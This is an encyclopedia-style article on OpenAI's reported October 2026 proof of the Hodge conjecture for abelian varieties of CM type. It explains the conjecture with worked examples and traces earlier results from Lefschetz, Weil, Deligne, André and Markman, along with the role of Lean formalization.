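# OpenAI's October 2026 proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture

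## What OpenAI published and what the Hodge conjecture says

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased AI models. One of them proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central open problem in algebraic geometry, which is the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Xie's survey of the release, *What the Machine Invented* (2026), lists the result as the rational Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties of CM type, a family of unusually symmetrical shapes. The result drew attention partly because people had expected more. The full conjecture is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize, and on 8 September OpenAI had announced a solution to another of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Later that month Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* reported that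 the Hodge conjecture might be next, but the full conjecture remains open. The Financial Times covered the special case in late November. Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* (2026), which retells that article for Russian readers, reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim welcomed the result but doubted whether anyone yet understood the proof.

### Varieties and their holes

The real solutions of the equation y² = x³ − x form a curve in the plane. Algebraic geometers also let x and y be complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a and b are real and i² = −1. Each complex number is described by two real numbers, so the complex solutions form a surface. Geometers add points "at infinity" to close the surface up. This equation needs only one such point, and the result is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Mathematicians call a curve of this kind an elliptic curve.

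An algebraic variety is the set of common solutions of one or more polynomial equations. The Hodge conjecture concerns varieties with complex coordinates that are projective (they include their points at infinity) and smooth (they have no corners and do not cross themselves). From here on, "variety" means a variety of this kind. A variety of complex dimension n has 2n real dimensions, so an elliptic curve, which has complex dimension 1, looks like a surface. A subvariety is a solution set inside a larger variety, and it may have corners. Its codimension is the larger variety's complex dimension minus its own, so a curve inside a four-dimensional variety has codimension 3.

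Topologists describe the holes in a shape X with a series of vector spaces, H⁰(X, Q), H¹(X, Q), H²(X, Q) and so on. An element of Hᵏ(X, Q) is called a cohomology class. One can picture it as a rule that assigns a rational number to every closed k-dimensional piece of X, where the number stays the same when the piece slides or stretches. The closed one-dimensional pieces of a torus are loops. One rule counts how many times a loop goes around the torus the long way, and another counts how many times it goes around the short way. Every other rule for loops is a combination of these two, so H¹ of a torus has dimension 2.

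### Types, cycles and Hodge classes

Another way to attach numbers to loops is to integrate along them. An elliptic curve has a natural complex coordinate z, and one can integrate dz, the small change in z, along any loop. With a suitable scale, the integral is 1 around the first of the two basic loops and a non-real complex number τ around the second. For y² = x³ − x, one can take τ = i. One can also integrate dz̄, the small change in the conjugate of z (the conjugate of a + bi is a − bi). These integrals are complex numbers, so the resulting classes belong to a larger space, H¹(X, C), which allows complex coefficients.

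On a variety with several coordinates, one can multiply expressions like dz and dz̄ together. A class has type (p,q) if it comes from expressions with p factors like dz and q factors like dz̄. The British geometer William Hodge worked out the underlying theory in the 1930s. Every class in H^k(X, C) is a unique sum of parts of types (p,q) with p + q = k. The parts of type (p,q) form a space H^{p,q}(X) of dimension h^{p,q}. For an elliptic curve, H¹ splits into a line spanned by dz, of type (1,0), and a line spanned by dz̄, of type (0,1).

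This split depends on more than topology. All elliptic curves are tori, so they have the same H¹(X, Q), but the position of the line spanned by dz relative to the rational classes changes with τ. The conjecture is about rational classes that lie entirely within one type.

An algebraic cycle is a formal combination of subvarieties of X, such as 2Z₁ − ⅓Z₂. "Formal" means that the expression is a list of subvarieties with a rational number beside each. A subvariety Z of codimension p has a cohomology class [Z] in H^{2p}(X, Q), which is a rule of the kind described above. It assigns a number to each closed piece of X with 2p real dimensions by moving the piece slightly into general position and counting the points where it crosses Z, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of crossing. The class of a cycle is the same combination of the classes of its subvarieties, so the class of 2Z₁ − ⅓Z₂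 is 2[Z₁] − ⅓[Z₂].

Such a class always has type (p,p). If Z has complex dimension m, it has only m independent coordinates, so any expression with more than m plain factors, or more than m conjugate ones, must repeat a factor and gives zero when integrated over Z. Only expressions with m factors of each kind can have a nonzero integral, so [Z] must have type (p,p).

So the class of an algebraic cycle meets two conditions: it is rational, and it has type (p,p). A class that meets both is a Hodge class, whether or not anyone knows of a cycle behind it. The Hodge conjecture is that there always is one:

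> Let X be a smooth projective variety over the complex numbers. For every p, each class in H^{2p}(X, Q) that lies in H^{p,p}(X) is a combination, with rational coefficients, of classes of subvarieties of X of codimension p.

Charles (2008) gives the same statement in the Open Problem Garden, an online collection of unsolved problems. The difficulty is that neither condition involves a subvariety. Rationality concerns fractions and type concerns integrals, so one can often verify both by linear algebra without knowing which polynomial equations would define one. Cao recounts in *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* that this made the French mathematician André Weil suspicious. Weil had found Hodge classes that a symmetry of the variety produces automatically, and he saw no reason why a subvariety should come with them.

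Mathematicians usually date the conjecture to an address that Hodge gave at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1950. Beauville, in *The Hodge conjecture*, puts it earlier. By that account Hodge had already raised the question, as part of a broader one now known as the general Hodge conjecture, well before the text that people often quote as the source. Even so it can hardly predate the theory of the 1930s on which it rests, and "century-old" fits it only loosely. (The "century-old math problem" of NPR's reports in late November 2026 appears to be the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.)

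### An example with numbers

Let E be an elliptic curve and let X = E × E, the variety of pairs (P, Q) of points of E, which has complex dimension 2. Let z and w be the coordinates on the first and second copies of E. The classes in H²(X, C) are combinations of products of two different factors chosen from dz, dw, dz̄ and dw̄. There are six such products, and they are independent, so H² has rank 6. The product dz dw has type (2,0), and dz̄ dw̄ has type (0,2). The other four, dz dz̄, dz dw̄, dw dz̄ and dw dw̄, have type (1,1), so h^{1,1} = 4.

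How many independent rational classes lie in that four-dimensional space? To find out, write z = x₁ + τx₂ and w = y₁ + τy₂, where x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ are real coordinates that each run from 0 to 1 round one of the four basic loops of X. A rational class is then

a dx₁dx₂ + b dy₁dy₂ + r dx₁dy₁ + s dx₁dy₂ + t dx₂dy₁ + u dx₂dy₂

with six rational coefficients. It has type (1,1) exactly when its product with dz dw is zero. (That product detects any part of type (0,2), and since a rational class is its own conjugate, it cannot have a (2,0) part without a (0,2) part.) Multiplying out takes two rules: swapping neighbouring factors changes the sign, and a repeated factor gives zero. What remains is one equation:

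rτ² − (s + t)τ + u = 0.

This is a quadratic equation for τ with rational coefficients. For most elliptic curves, τ satisfies it only if every coefficient is zero. Then r = 0, u = 0 and t = −s, which leaves a, b and s free, so the Hodge classes of E × E have rank 3.

For some curves, τ does solve a quadratic equation with rational coefficients. That equation and its multiples provide one more free coefficient, so the rank is 4. These are the elliptic curves with complex multiplication (CM). Points on any elliptic curve can be added together, so a point can be multiplied by a whole number. On a CM curve, a point can also be multiplied by certain complex numbers that are not real, and this symmetry gives the curves their name. On y² = x³ − x, for instance, multiplication by i sends the point (x, y) to (−x, iy). The new point satisfies the equation because squaring iy changes the sign of the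 left-hand side, and replacing x by −x changes the sign of the right-hand side.

The conjecture says that curves inside E × E account for all these classes. For every E, these curves include the horizontal copy E × {0}, the vertical copy {0} × E, and the diagonal, which consists of the pairs (P, P). (Here 0 is the zero for the addition of points, which on y² = x³ − x is the point at infinity.) Other curves exist, but for a general E they yield no new classes. For example, the graph of doubling, which consists of the pairs (P, 2P), has a class equal to twice the diagonal plus twice the vertical copy minus the horizontal copy.

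A CM curve supplies the fourth class through its extra symmetry. For y² = x³ − x, take the graph of multiplication by i, the pairs (P, iP). One can confirm that it is new by counting the points where the four curves meet:

| | E × {0} | {0} × E | Diagonal | Graph of i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E × {0} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {0} × E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Graph of i | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

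The zeros appear because each curve can be shifted to a copy that never meets it. The 2 counts the points that multiplication by i fixes, which are the point at infinity and (0, 0), the only solution of (x, y) = (−x, iy) on the curve. If one of the four classes were a combination of the others, the determinant of this table would be zero. It is −4, so the classes are independent and span the full rank-4 space.

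The general curve does not refute the conjecture, even though h^{1,1} is 4 and curves supply only three classes. The quadratic equation shows that the fourth dimension of H^{1,1} contains no further rational class when E is general, and the conjecture applies only to rational classes. Baez (2022), in *Hodge conjecture*, an exchange of e-mails with James Dolan, discusses a similar puzzle about why what one first learns about such classes on abelian varieties does not already disprove the conjecture.

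E × E is an easy case because its interesting classes have p = 1, and Solomon Lefschetz settled that case for every variety in 1924. The harder cases begin with p = 2 on varieties of dimension four, which can have Hodge classes that are not combinations of products of codimension-one classes. Broe and Jiang (2026), in *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds*, credit the first example to David Mumford. It was an abelian variety of CM type.

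### Special cases and the Clay prize

A special case of the conjecture restricts the statement to one family of varieties or one kind of class. The calculation above settles the case of E × E. OpenAI's result covers one family, the abelian varieties of CM type.

An abelian variety is a projective variety whose points can be added, as on an elliptic curve. Topologically it is a torus, possibly of higher dimension. E is an abelian variety of dimension 1, and E × E is one of dimension 2. An abelian variety is of CM type if it has as many symmetries like multiplication by i as its dimension allows. These varieties are rare. In dimension 1 they are the curves whose τ solves a quadratic equation with rational coefficients, and only countably many of the possible τ do. *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (2026), a survey of the surrounding field, compares the CM points in the space of all abelian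 varieties to the torsion points on a single abelian variety, which are the points that give zero when multiplied by some positive whole number.

The rarity of CM abelian varieties does not make the conjecture easy to prove for them. Extra symmetry tends to create extra Hodge classes, as it did for the CM curve in the example, so the conjecture requires more subvarieties on a CM abelian variety than on its less symmetrical neighbours.

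Mathematicians without access to OpenAI's model were also proving special cases. *On the Hodge conjecture for hyper-Kähler varieties of generalized Kummer type*, also from October 2026, proves the conjecture for varieties of that type whose dimension is divisible by four. Hyper-Kähler varieties are even-dimensional varieties with a particularly rigid geometry, and generalized Kummer is one type of them. Previously, the conjecture was known in full for this type only in dimensions four and six. Other results are restricted to one kind of class instead. Eyal Markman's 2025 theorem on abelian fourfolds, which Broe and Jiang use heavily, is about the classes that had worried Weil.

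None of these results wins the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for the Hodge conjecture, because the prize problem concerns every smooth projective variety and every p. A proof for CM abelian varieties does not cover other abelian varieties, or varieties that are not abelian, such as a typical one defined by a single equation of high degree. Adding the Kummer-type varieties still leaves out nearly all varieties. The institute, a private foundation, announced a prize fund of seven million dollars at the Collège de France in Paris on 24 May 2000. *The Millennium Prize Problems*, by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, explains that the fund is divided equally among seven problems, with no time limit. The volume also contains the official description of each problem, including Pierre Deligne's description of the Hodge conjecture.

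Disproving the conjecture would require only one Hodge class on one variety, with a proof that no algebraic cycle has that class. Before the release, there was a rumour that OpenAI had found such a counterexample, and Cao's essay opens with it. The released manuscript instead shows that no counterexample exists among the CM abelian varieties, the source of Mumford's troublesome example.

### Lean and formalization

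OpenAI released many of its proofs in two forms, as ordinary papers and as files in Lean. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of 6 October, describes Lean as a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. A very small example looks like this:

`theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` is the statement that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b, and the part after it is the proof, here a reference to a fact already in Lean's library. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks that the proof proves that statement and rejects the file if any step doesn't follow. It checks proofs with thousands or millions of lines in the same way. Lean also accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning, so a file can contain a precise statement that nobody has proved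 yet.

Formalization means rewriting an ordinary statement and its proof in such a language. Formalizing a substantial theorem used to take people months or years. AI systems now do much of this work. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, covered the change in November 2026.

A successful check removes nearly all doubt about the steps of a proof, but a person must still read the statement and the definitions behind it. If someone formalizing the Hodge conjecture mistakenly defined a Hodge class so that p could only be 1, Lean would accept a correct proof, but the theorem would be the one that Lefschetz proved in 1924. For some problems this reading takes minutes. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of one of OpenAI's results on prime numbers is nine lines long and uses a standard library definition.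 The statement of the Hodge conjecture is harder to check because it depends on the definitions of projective varieties, rational cohomology, types and cycle classes, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means.

Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems in the release. The Hodge result did not have one. Xie's survey lists it as "not formalized" as of 11 October, so anyone checking the proof at that point had to read it.

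## What was proved about the conjecture from 1924 to 2025

Before 2026, mathematicians had proved the conjecture for every variety when p = 1, but only for some families when p is larger. They worked hardest on abelian varieties, where linear algebra is enough to find all the Hodge classes. Their best reasons to doubt the conjecture came from these varieties, as did the largest advance, in 2025.

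### The case p = 1

Cycles of codimension 1 are called divisors. Lefschetz proved in 1924 that every Hodge class in H²(X, Q) is the class of a divisor. The usual modern proof uses line bundles. A line bundle attaches a copy of the complex numbers to each point of X, and these copies can twist as the point moves, much as the strip in a Möbius band does. A class in H²(X, Z), the version of H² with integer coefficients, records the twisting.

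The proof first multiplies a Hodge class by a whole number to clear its denominators. There is a topological line bundle whose twisting matches the resulting integer class. The geometric argument needs this bundle to be holomorphic, which means that functions of z alone, without z̄, describe how its copies of the complex numbers fit together. The bundle can be made holomorphic if the class has no part of type (0,2), and a class of type (1,1) has none. Because X is projective, every holomorphic line bundle on it has a section, which is like a function except that its value at each point lies in the copy attached to that point. A section may have zeros and poles, and the zeros minus the poles form a divisor whose class is that integer class.

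For p ≥ 2, nobody knows a substitute for the middle step. Some topological bundles of higher rank carry the right class, but the fact that the class has type (p,p) no longer guarantees that any of them is holomorphic.

The hard Lefschetz theorem extends this result to p = n − 1, where n is the dimension of X. Intersecting with n − 2 hyperplanes gives a one-to-one correspondence between the Hodge classes in H² and those in H^{2n−2}, so every Hodge class with p = n − 1 comes from intersecting a divisor with hyperplanes to get a curve. The cases p = 0 and p = n are trivial, since the only classes there are multiples of X itself and of a point. These results prove the conjecture for varieties of dimension three or less, and the first case they leave open is p = 2 in dimension four.

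### Hodge's version, with integers

In his 1950 address, Hodge asked whether every integer class of type (p,p) is a combination of subvarieties with integer coefficients, which is a stronger statement than the modern conjecture. Lefschetz had proved this for p = 1, and there was little reason at the time to expect a different answer for larger p. Cao describes the early conjecture as a natural extrapolation from Lefschetz's theorem.

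Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch refuted the integer version in 1962. Integer cohomology can contain torsion classes, which are nonzero but have a nonzero multiple equal to zero. A torsion class becomes zero with complex coefficients, so it automatically satisfies the conjecture's condition on Hodge type. Atiyah and Hirzebruch used certain cohomology operations that send the class of every subvariety to zero. They constructed a variety with a torsion class that one of these operations does not send to zero.

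János Kollár showed in 1992 that the integer version is false even when torsion is ignored. One counterexample is a very general threefold X (one outside countably many exceptional families) defined by a single equation of degree 125 in four-dimensional projective space. The group H⁴(X, Z) is generated by a class of degree 1, but every curve on X has a degree divisible by 5, so no integer combination of curves has that class.

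Neither example contradicts the conjecture with rational coefficients. Torsion classes vanish over the rationals, and Kollár's generator is 1/125 of the class of the curve where a plane cuts the threefold. The examples do rule out any proof that would produce a cycle with integer coefficients for every integral Hodge class. After 1962, "the Hodge conjecture" came to mean the rational version.

### Hodge classes that do not come from divisors

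Products of classes in H¹ generate all the other cohomology of an abelian variety. If the Hodge classes in H² also generated all the other Hodge classes, Lefschetz's theorem would imply the conjecture for that variety, because a product of divisor classes is the class of an intersection of divisors. Mumford and John Tate tried this approach in the 1960s. It works for most abelian varieties, but Cao recounts that Mumford then found a CM fourfold on which it fails.

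The example below is not Mumford's own, but it fails for the same reason and one can write down its ingredients. Let C be the curve y³ = x⁴ + x, which has genus 3 (as a surface, it has three handles). Its Jacobian J is an abelian variety of dimension 3 with the same H¹ as C. The classes of type (1,0) have a basis

a₁ = dx/y², a₂ = x dx/y², a₃ = dx/y.

Let ω be a cube root of 1 other than 1. Multiplying y by ω is a symmetry of C that multiplies a₁ and a₂ by ω, and a₃ by ω². Let F be the elliptic curve v² = u³ + 1, with b = du/v. Multiplying u by ω² is a symmetry of F that multiplies b by ω². Together, these symmetries give a symmetry g of the abelian fourfold A = J × F.

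Taking complex conjugates turns ω² into ω, so g multiplies ā₃ and b̄ by ω. There are eight basic classes in H¹(A, C), and g multiplies exactly four of them by ω: a₁, a₂, ā₃ and b̄. Their product

P = a₁ a₂ ā₃ b̄

has two factors of type (1,0) and two of type (0,1), so it has type (2,2). P is not a rational class, but P and its conjugate P̄ span a space that contains two independent rational classes. These are Hodge classes.

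The classes spanned by P and P̄ do not come from divisors. J has a further symmetry of order nine, which can be used to show that all rational classes of type (1,1) on A are combinations of a₁ā₁, a₂ā₂, a₃ā₃ and bb̄. In a product of two of these, every letter appears with its conjugate. Neither P nor P̄ contains a letter together with its conjugate, so no combination of divisor products can equal P, P̄ or any nonzero class they span.

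### Weil's explanation

Tate told Weil about Mumford's fourfold in 1965. According to Cao, Weil quickly saw that it belonged to a four-dimensional family whose members all have extra Hodge classes for the same reason. A balanced action by one imaginary quadratic field is enough to produce these classes, even without full complex multiplication.

Let K = Q(√−d) be such a field, where d is a positive whole number, and let A be an abelian variety of dimension 2n. K acts on A if A has a symmetry whose square is multiplication by −m²d for some positive whole number m. In the example, d = 3, n = 2 and m = 1, and the symmetry is 2g + 1, since g² + g + 1 = 0 gives (2g + 1)² = −3.

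1. H¹(A, C) has dimension 4n. The symmetry splits it into two eigenspaces: W, on which it multiplies by √−d, and W̄, on which it multiplies by −√−d. The symmetry acts on rational classes, so complex conjugation exchanges the two spaces, and each has dimension 2n.
2. The classes of type (1,0) form a space of dimension 2n. A is of Weil type if n of these dimensions lie in W and n in W̄.
3. Conjugation turns the n directions of type (1,0) in W̄ into n directions of type (0,1) in W. So W has n directions of each type.
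4. Multiply together a basis of W, chosen so that n of its members have type (1,0) and n have type (0,1). The product w spans the top exterior power of W, which is a line in H^{2n}(A, C). It has n factors of each type, so its type is (n,n).
5. The equations that define W have coefficients in K. After rescaling, one can therefore write w = r + s√−d, where r and s are rational classes. Since r = (w + w̄)/2 and s = (w − w̄)/(2√−d), both are combinations of classes of type (n,n).

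The rational combinations of r and s are the Weil classes. They are Hodge classes by construction, and the construction does not use any subvarieties. The balance in the second step is essential because if a fourfold had three (1,0) directions in W and one in W̄, then w would have type (3,1), and r and s would not be Hodge classes.

Van Geemen and Rapagnetta (2026), in *Hyperkähler sixfolds, abelian fourfolds of Weil type and a Hodge class*, explain why Weil classes are new on a very general fourfold of Weil type. There the rational classes of type (1,1) are all multiples of a single class h. An element k of K multiplies h by kk̄, so it multiplies h² by (kk̄)². It multiplies w by k⁴ and w̄ by k̄⁴. For most k these numbers are all different, so h² cannot be a Weil class. The action of K also means that if one nonzero Weil class comes from a cycle, then every Weil class on the variety does,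 because applying K to that cycle produces cycles for the others.

### The case for doubt

Weil tried to show that the cycles did not exist. According to Cao, Weil told Tate that since Tate and Mumford believed the conjecture, it was up to them to exhibit the cycles. Weil later wrote of the conjecture that there was "not the slightest reason to believe it" and that a counterexample would be a service to geometers.

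Weil's argument had some force, because the evidence for the conjecture was mostly Lefschetz's theorem, whose proof depends on line bundles and does not help with p = 2. Weil classes exist on whole families of varieties, and the conjecture requires algebraic cycles that represent them on every member. Weil classes also exist on complex tori that are not projective, where the analogous statement is false. Claire Voisin showed in 2002 that on some of these tori, of dimension four, Weil classes do not come from subvarieties or even from coherent sheaves, which are a more flexible source of classes. So any proof of the conjecture for abelian varieties must use the fact that they are projective.

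The lack of progress also weakened mathematicians' confidence in the conjecture as a whole. After fifty years they still could not prove that Weil classes come from cycles. According to Cao, the number theorist James Milne remarked that abelian varieties ought to have been one of the easier cases. But a long failure to prove something is weak evidence that it is false. Weil and others had also failed to find a counterexample, even though the candidates were completely explicit.

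### Deligne's theorem

Some of the best evidence for the conjecture came from Weil's own ideas. The number theorist Benedict Gross adapted one of them to prove an identity between certain integrals. Cao relates that when Gross explained the result to Pierre Deligne, Deligne asked whether Gross had proved the Hodge conjecture. A few weeks later Deligne sent Gross a three-page manuscript that grew into the theorem that all Hodge classes on abelian varieties are absolute Hodge classes.

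If the equations of a variety X contain the number √2, replacing it with −√2 throughout gives another variety. More generally, let σ be any rearrangement of the complex numbers that respects addition and multiplication, and write σX for the variety obtained by applying σ to all the coefficients of X's equations. Every such σ except the identity and complex conjugation is discontinuous, so X and σX need not have the same topology. But if Z is a subvariety of X, then σZ is a subvariety of σX, and the class of Z corresponds naturally to the class of σZ.

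One can also carry any Hodge class from X to σX, because algebraic expressions like dx/y² can describe cohomology with complex coefficients. But there is no obvious reason for the result to be rational again (after the standard adjustment by a power of 2πi). A class is absolute Hodge if it stays a rational class of type (p,p) for every σ. Classes of cycles have this property, so the Hodge conjecture implies that all Hodge classes do. Deligne proved this for all Hodge classes on abelian varieties, including Weil classes.

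The proof comes close to giving actual cycles. Milne (2022), in *Hodge classes on abelian varieties*, presents it in terms of classes that one can reach from cycles by two kinds of move. One move pulls a class back along a map between varieties. The other carries a class along a connected family of varieties, from one member to all the rest, provided it stays a Hodge class throughout. Both moves preserve the property of being absolute Hodge. Deligne showed that they reach every Hodge class on every abelian variety:

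- A Hodge class on any abelian variety lies in a family that contains a member of CM type.
- On a CM abelian variety, one can express the Hodge classes through Weil classes.
- The Weil classes in question lie in families that contain a member on which they do come from cycles.

The second kind of move is missing for the Hodge conjecture. Alexander Grothendieck's variational Hodge conjecture would supply it. It says that if a class comes from a cycle on one member of a family, and remains a Hodge class on the others, then it comes from a cycle on those too. Milne notes that this would imply the full Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties. Work by Salman Abdulali and Yves André shows that another of Grothendieck's conjectures, the standard conjecture of Lefschetz type, would do the same.

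In 1995 Eduardo Cattani, Deligne and Aroldo Kaplan confirmed a different prediction, this time for all varieties. Cycles vary algebraically, so if the conjecture is true, polynomial equations must pick out the members of an algebraic family on which a given class is a Hodge class. The three proved that such equations exist, although the definition of a Hodge class uses integrals and gives no reason to expect polynomials. None of these theorems produces a new cycle, but a counterexample on an abelian variety would have to pass every test that Deligne's theorem covers.

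### André's reduction of the CM case

In 1992, André found that the middle step of Deligne's argument takes a particularly simple form for CM abelian varieties. It starts from a criterion that Henry Pohlmann published in 1968. On a CM abelian variety, H¹ has a basis of letters like a₁, ā₃ and b̄ in the example, each of type (1,0) or (0,1). Products of 2p different letters form a basis of H^{2p}. The Galois group of a suitable number field (the symmetries of the field's arithmetic) permutes the letters, and a rational class that contains one product must contain all its translates under this group. So a product contributes to the Hodge classes exactly when it and all its translates have p letters of each type. In the example, the only translates of P are P and P̄, up to sign, and both have two letters of each type.

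André assigned each of the 2p letters in such a product a CM abelian variety on which one large field K acts. Let B be the product of these varieties. By Pohlmann's condition, the types balance, so B is of Weil type for K. There is a map from A to B, and pulling back the Weil classes of B along it gives Hodge classes on A that account for the chosen product and its translates. Doing this for every eligible product gives all the Hodge classes on A, so every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety is a sum of pullbacks of Weil classes.

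This reduced the CM case to a question about Weil classes alone. Weil had studied such classes for quadratic fields, but here the field K is generally larger, and B can have a much higher dimension than A. For the fourfold J × F above, K has degree 6 over the rationals and B has dimension 12. However, B is always of the "split" kind, the case in which geometers have had the most success.

*A holomorphic (2,2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type* (2026) cites a different, later reduction by Fumio Hazama, who showed that if the conjecture holds for p = 2 on all CM abelian varieties, it also holds for higher p. This reduction, too, involves other dimensions, since treating even a single variety requires the case p = 2 on varieties of every dimension.

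### Weil classes on fourfolds

Weil's families depend on K and on another invariant, the discriminant. The field K and a suitable divisor class on A define a Hermitian form on the 2n-dimensional K-vector space H₁(A, Q). Changing the basis multiplies the form's determinant, a rational number, by a factor kk̄, and the discriminant is the determinant up to such factors. For K = Q(i), these factors are the nonzero sums of two rational squares, so 1 and 2 represent the same discriminant, but 1 and 3 do not. For each K and each possible discriminant, there is essentially one n²-dimensional family of varieties of Weil type. Van Geemen and Rapagnetta show that the split case is the one with discriminant (−1)ⁿ, and that a family belongs to it if it contains a product Y × Y, where Y is a general abelian variety, without extra symmetries.

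For decades, geometers could prove that Weil classes come from cycles only for particular fields K. Chad Schoen proved it for all fourfolds with K = Q(√−3), which include the example J × F, and for those with K = Q(i) and discriminant 1. Bert van Geemen gave another proof of the latter case. Kenji Koike then proved it for sixfolds with K = Q(i) and discriminant −1, which implies the result for fourfolds with K = Q(i) and any discriminant. These proofs relied on geometry specific to the two fields. In a paper published in 2023, Eyal Markman gave the first proof that covers every imaginary quadratic field, for fourfolds of discriminant 1.

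In February 2025, Markman proved in *Cycles on abelian 2n-folds of Weil type from secant sheaves* that Weil classes come from algebraic cycles on all abelian sixfolds of Weil type with discriminant −1. His argument follows the same outline as Deligne's. He found a cycle on one member of the family, then carried it to the others. His main contribution was to make the second step work for actual algebraic cycles.

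Markman started with the Jacobian X of a curve C of genus 3. The product of X with its dual, another abelian threefold, is a sixfold of Weil type. He placed d + 1 shifted copies of C inside X, along with d + 1 shifted copies of its mirror image −C, and used them to define two sheaves on X. (A sheaf here is a generalized vector bundle whose rank may jump at some points.) A transformation due to Dmitri Orlov turns the two sheaves into one sheaf of rank 8d on the sixfold. Its characteristic classes come from cycles, as they do for any sheaf on a projective variety. One of these classes and its images under K span a space that contains the Weil classes. That class also remains a Hodge class as the sixfold deforms within its nine-dimensional family.

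Ragnar-Olaf Buchweitz and Hubert Flenner had proved that the sheaf itself extends along the deformation if a certain map, which measures the obstructions, is injective. Markman's first sheaf does not meet this condition. He therefore arranged the copies of C so that a finite group permutes them, and divided by the group. The new sheaf, which is on a quotient of the sixfold, meets the condition once the theorem is extended to slightly more general "twisted" sheaves. It therefore extends to all nearby members of the family, and the result then follows for the entire family.

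The result for sixfolds implies the result for fourfolds by a trick of Schoen's. Discriminants multiply in products, so a fourfold of discriminant δ times an abelian surface of discriminant −δ is a sixfold of discriminant −δ². This is the same as −1 because δ² is an allowed factor. The sixfold therefore belongs to the family that Markman treated, and its Weil classes come from cycles. Each of these classes is the product of a Weil class on the fourfold and one on the surface. Intersecting with a divisor on the surface and projecting to the fourfold gives a cycle there.

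Ben Moonen and Yuri Zarhin had shown in the 1990s that Weil classes and products of divisors together span the Hodge classes in codimension 2 on every simple abelian fourfold, meaning one that does not break up into smaller abelian varieties. Other results covered the fourfolds that do break up. Markman's theorem showed that the Weil classes, which had led Weil to doubt the conjecture, satisfy it in dimension four. This completed the proof of the Hodge conjecture for all abelian fourfolds.

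Two months later Floccari and Fu (2025), in *The Hodge conjecture for Weil fourfolds with discriminant 1 via singular OG6-varieties*, gave a different proof of part of this result. Their proof uses singular six-dimensional hyper-Kähler varieties related to an example found by Kieran O'Grady. The singular points of such a variety form a copy of B/±1, the space obtained from an abelian fourfold B by gluing each point b to −b. B is always of Weil type with discriminant 1, and every such fourfold arises in this way up to finite-to-one maps. The singular variety also has a double cover containing a copy of B/±1, which supplies the cycle needed for the proof.

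Their method covers fewer discriminants than Markman's but avoids the difficult sheaves, so it independently checks the case it covers. It also proves the conjecture for all powers B × B × … × B, a result Floccari had already obtained from Markman's earlier theorem. The result for powers does not follow automatically from the result for B, because B × B can have Hodge classes that do not come from those on B.

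### Integer coefficients again

The counterexamples of Atiyah, Hirzebruch and Kollár left open whether the integer version holds on abelian varieties, whose integer cohomology has no torsion. In July 2025, Engel, de Gaay Fortman and Schreieder proved in *Matroids and the integral Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties* that it fails there too, in every dimension from four up.

Engel and colleagues studied principally polarized abelian varieties. Such a variety of dimension g has a divisor Θ whose g-fold intersection with itself is g! points, the smallest number possible. On a very general one, the integer Hodge classes of codimension c are the whole-number multiples of [Θ]ᶜ/c!. For c = g − 1, [Θ]ᶜ/c! is called the minimal class, which is the class of a curve in its own Jacobian. They proved that for every c from 2 to g − 1, integer cycles give only even multiples of [Θ]ᶜ/c!. So any curve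 on a very general fourfold of this kind meets Θ in a multiple of 8 points, counted with multiplicity, whereas the integer conjecture would allow 4.

Engel and colleagues let the abelian variety degenerate, so that some of the loops on the torus shrink to points. A combinatorial object called a matroid records the linear relations among the shrinking loops. When the Jacobian of a curve degenerates, the matroid is cographic, meaning that it comes from a graph in a particular way. They showed that if the class of a curve were an odd multiple of the minimal class, the matroid of the abelian variety would have to be cographic too. In dimension four they chose a degeneration whose matroid is that of the complete graph on five points. That graph cannot be drawn in the plane without crossings, so its matroid is not cographic.

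With rational coefficients these varieties pose no difficulty, because intersecting c copies of Θ gives a cycle of class [Θ]ᶜ, which can then be divided by c!. In dimensions four and five, twice [Θ]ᶜ/c! comes from an integer cycle. In a sequel, Engel and colleagues found that in dimension six the smallest multiple of the minimal class that comes from a curve is 6. In a single year, mathematicians proved the rational conjecture for all abelian fourfolds and disproved the integer one for most of those with a principal polarization.

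### What was open on 1 January 2026

In the 1980s, Sergei Tankeev showed that divisors generate all the Hodge classes on simple abelian varieties of prime dimension, which include the simple fivefolds. The remaining abelian fivefolds are products, up to finite-to-one maps. The March 2026 version of the article by Engel and colleagues credits Markman with a proof of the Hodge conjecture for all abelian varieties of dimension five. It cites a paper that Markman first posted in September 2025, so the result dates from between those two months.

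In dimension six and above, the conjecture was open for abelian varieties in general. Markman's theorem covers Weil classes on sixfolds only when the discriminant is −1. *McMullen's Curve, the Weil Locus, and the Hodge Conjecture for Abelian Sixfolds* (March 2026) describes Weil classes on certain other sixfolds as "inaccessible by current methods". No comparable theorem covered all quadratic fields in dimension eight and above, and even less was known about the larger fields in André's reduction.

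The conjecture was also unproved for CM abelian varieties in general. Mathematicians could prove it where divisors generate the Hodge classes and, by Markman's theorem, in dimension four, but not for all powers of CM fourfolds. Li (2026), in *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture*, settled those only in September 2026, by combining Markman's theorem with a criterion of Milne's. A few weeks earlier, *A holomorphic (2,2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type* had proved a weaker statement for CM abelian varieties of every dimension. It derives each Hodge class with p = 2, up to a denominator, from objects made of holomorphic functions. The article, dated 31 August, lists replacing these with algebraic objects as the step missing from a proof of the conjecture. OpenAI's theorem followed five weeks later and, as Xie records, covers every codimension.

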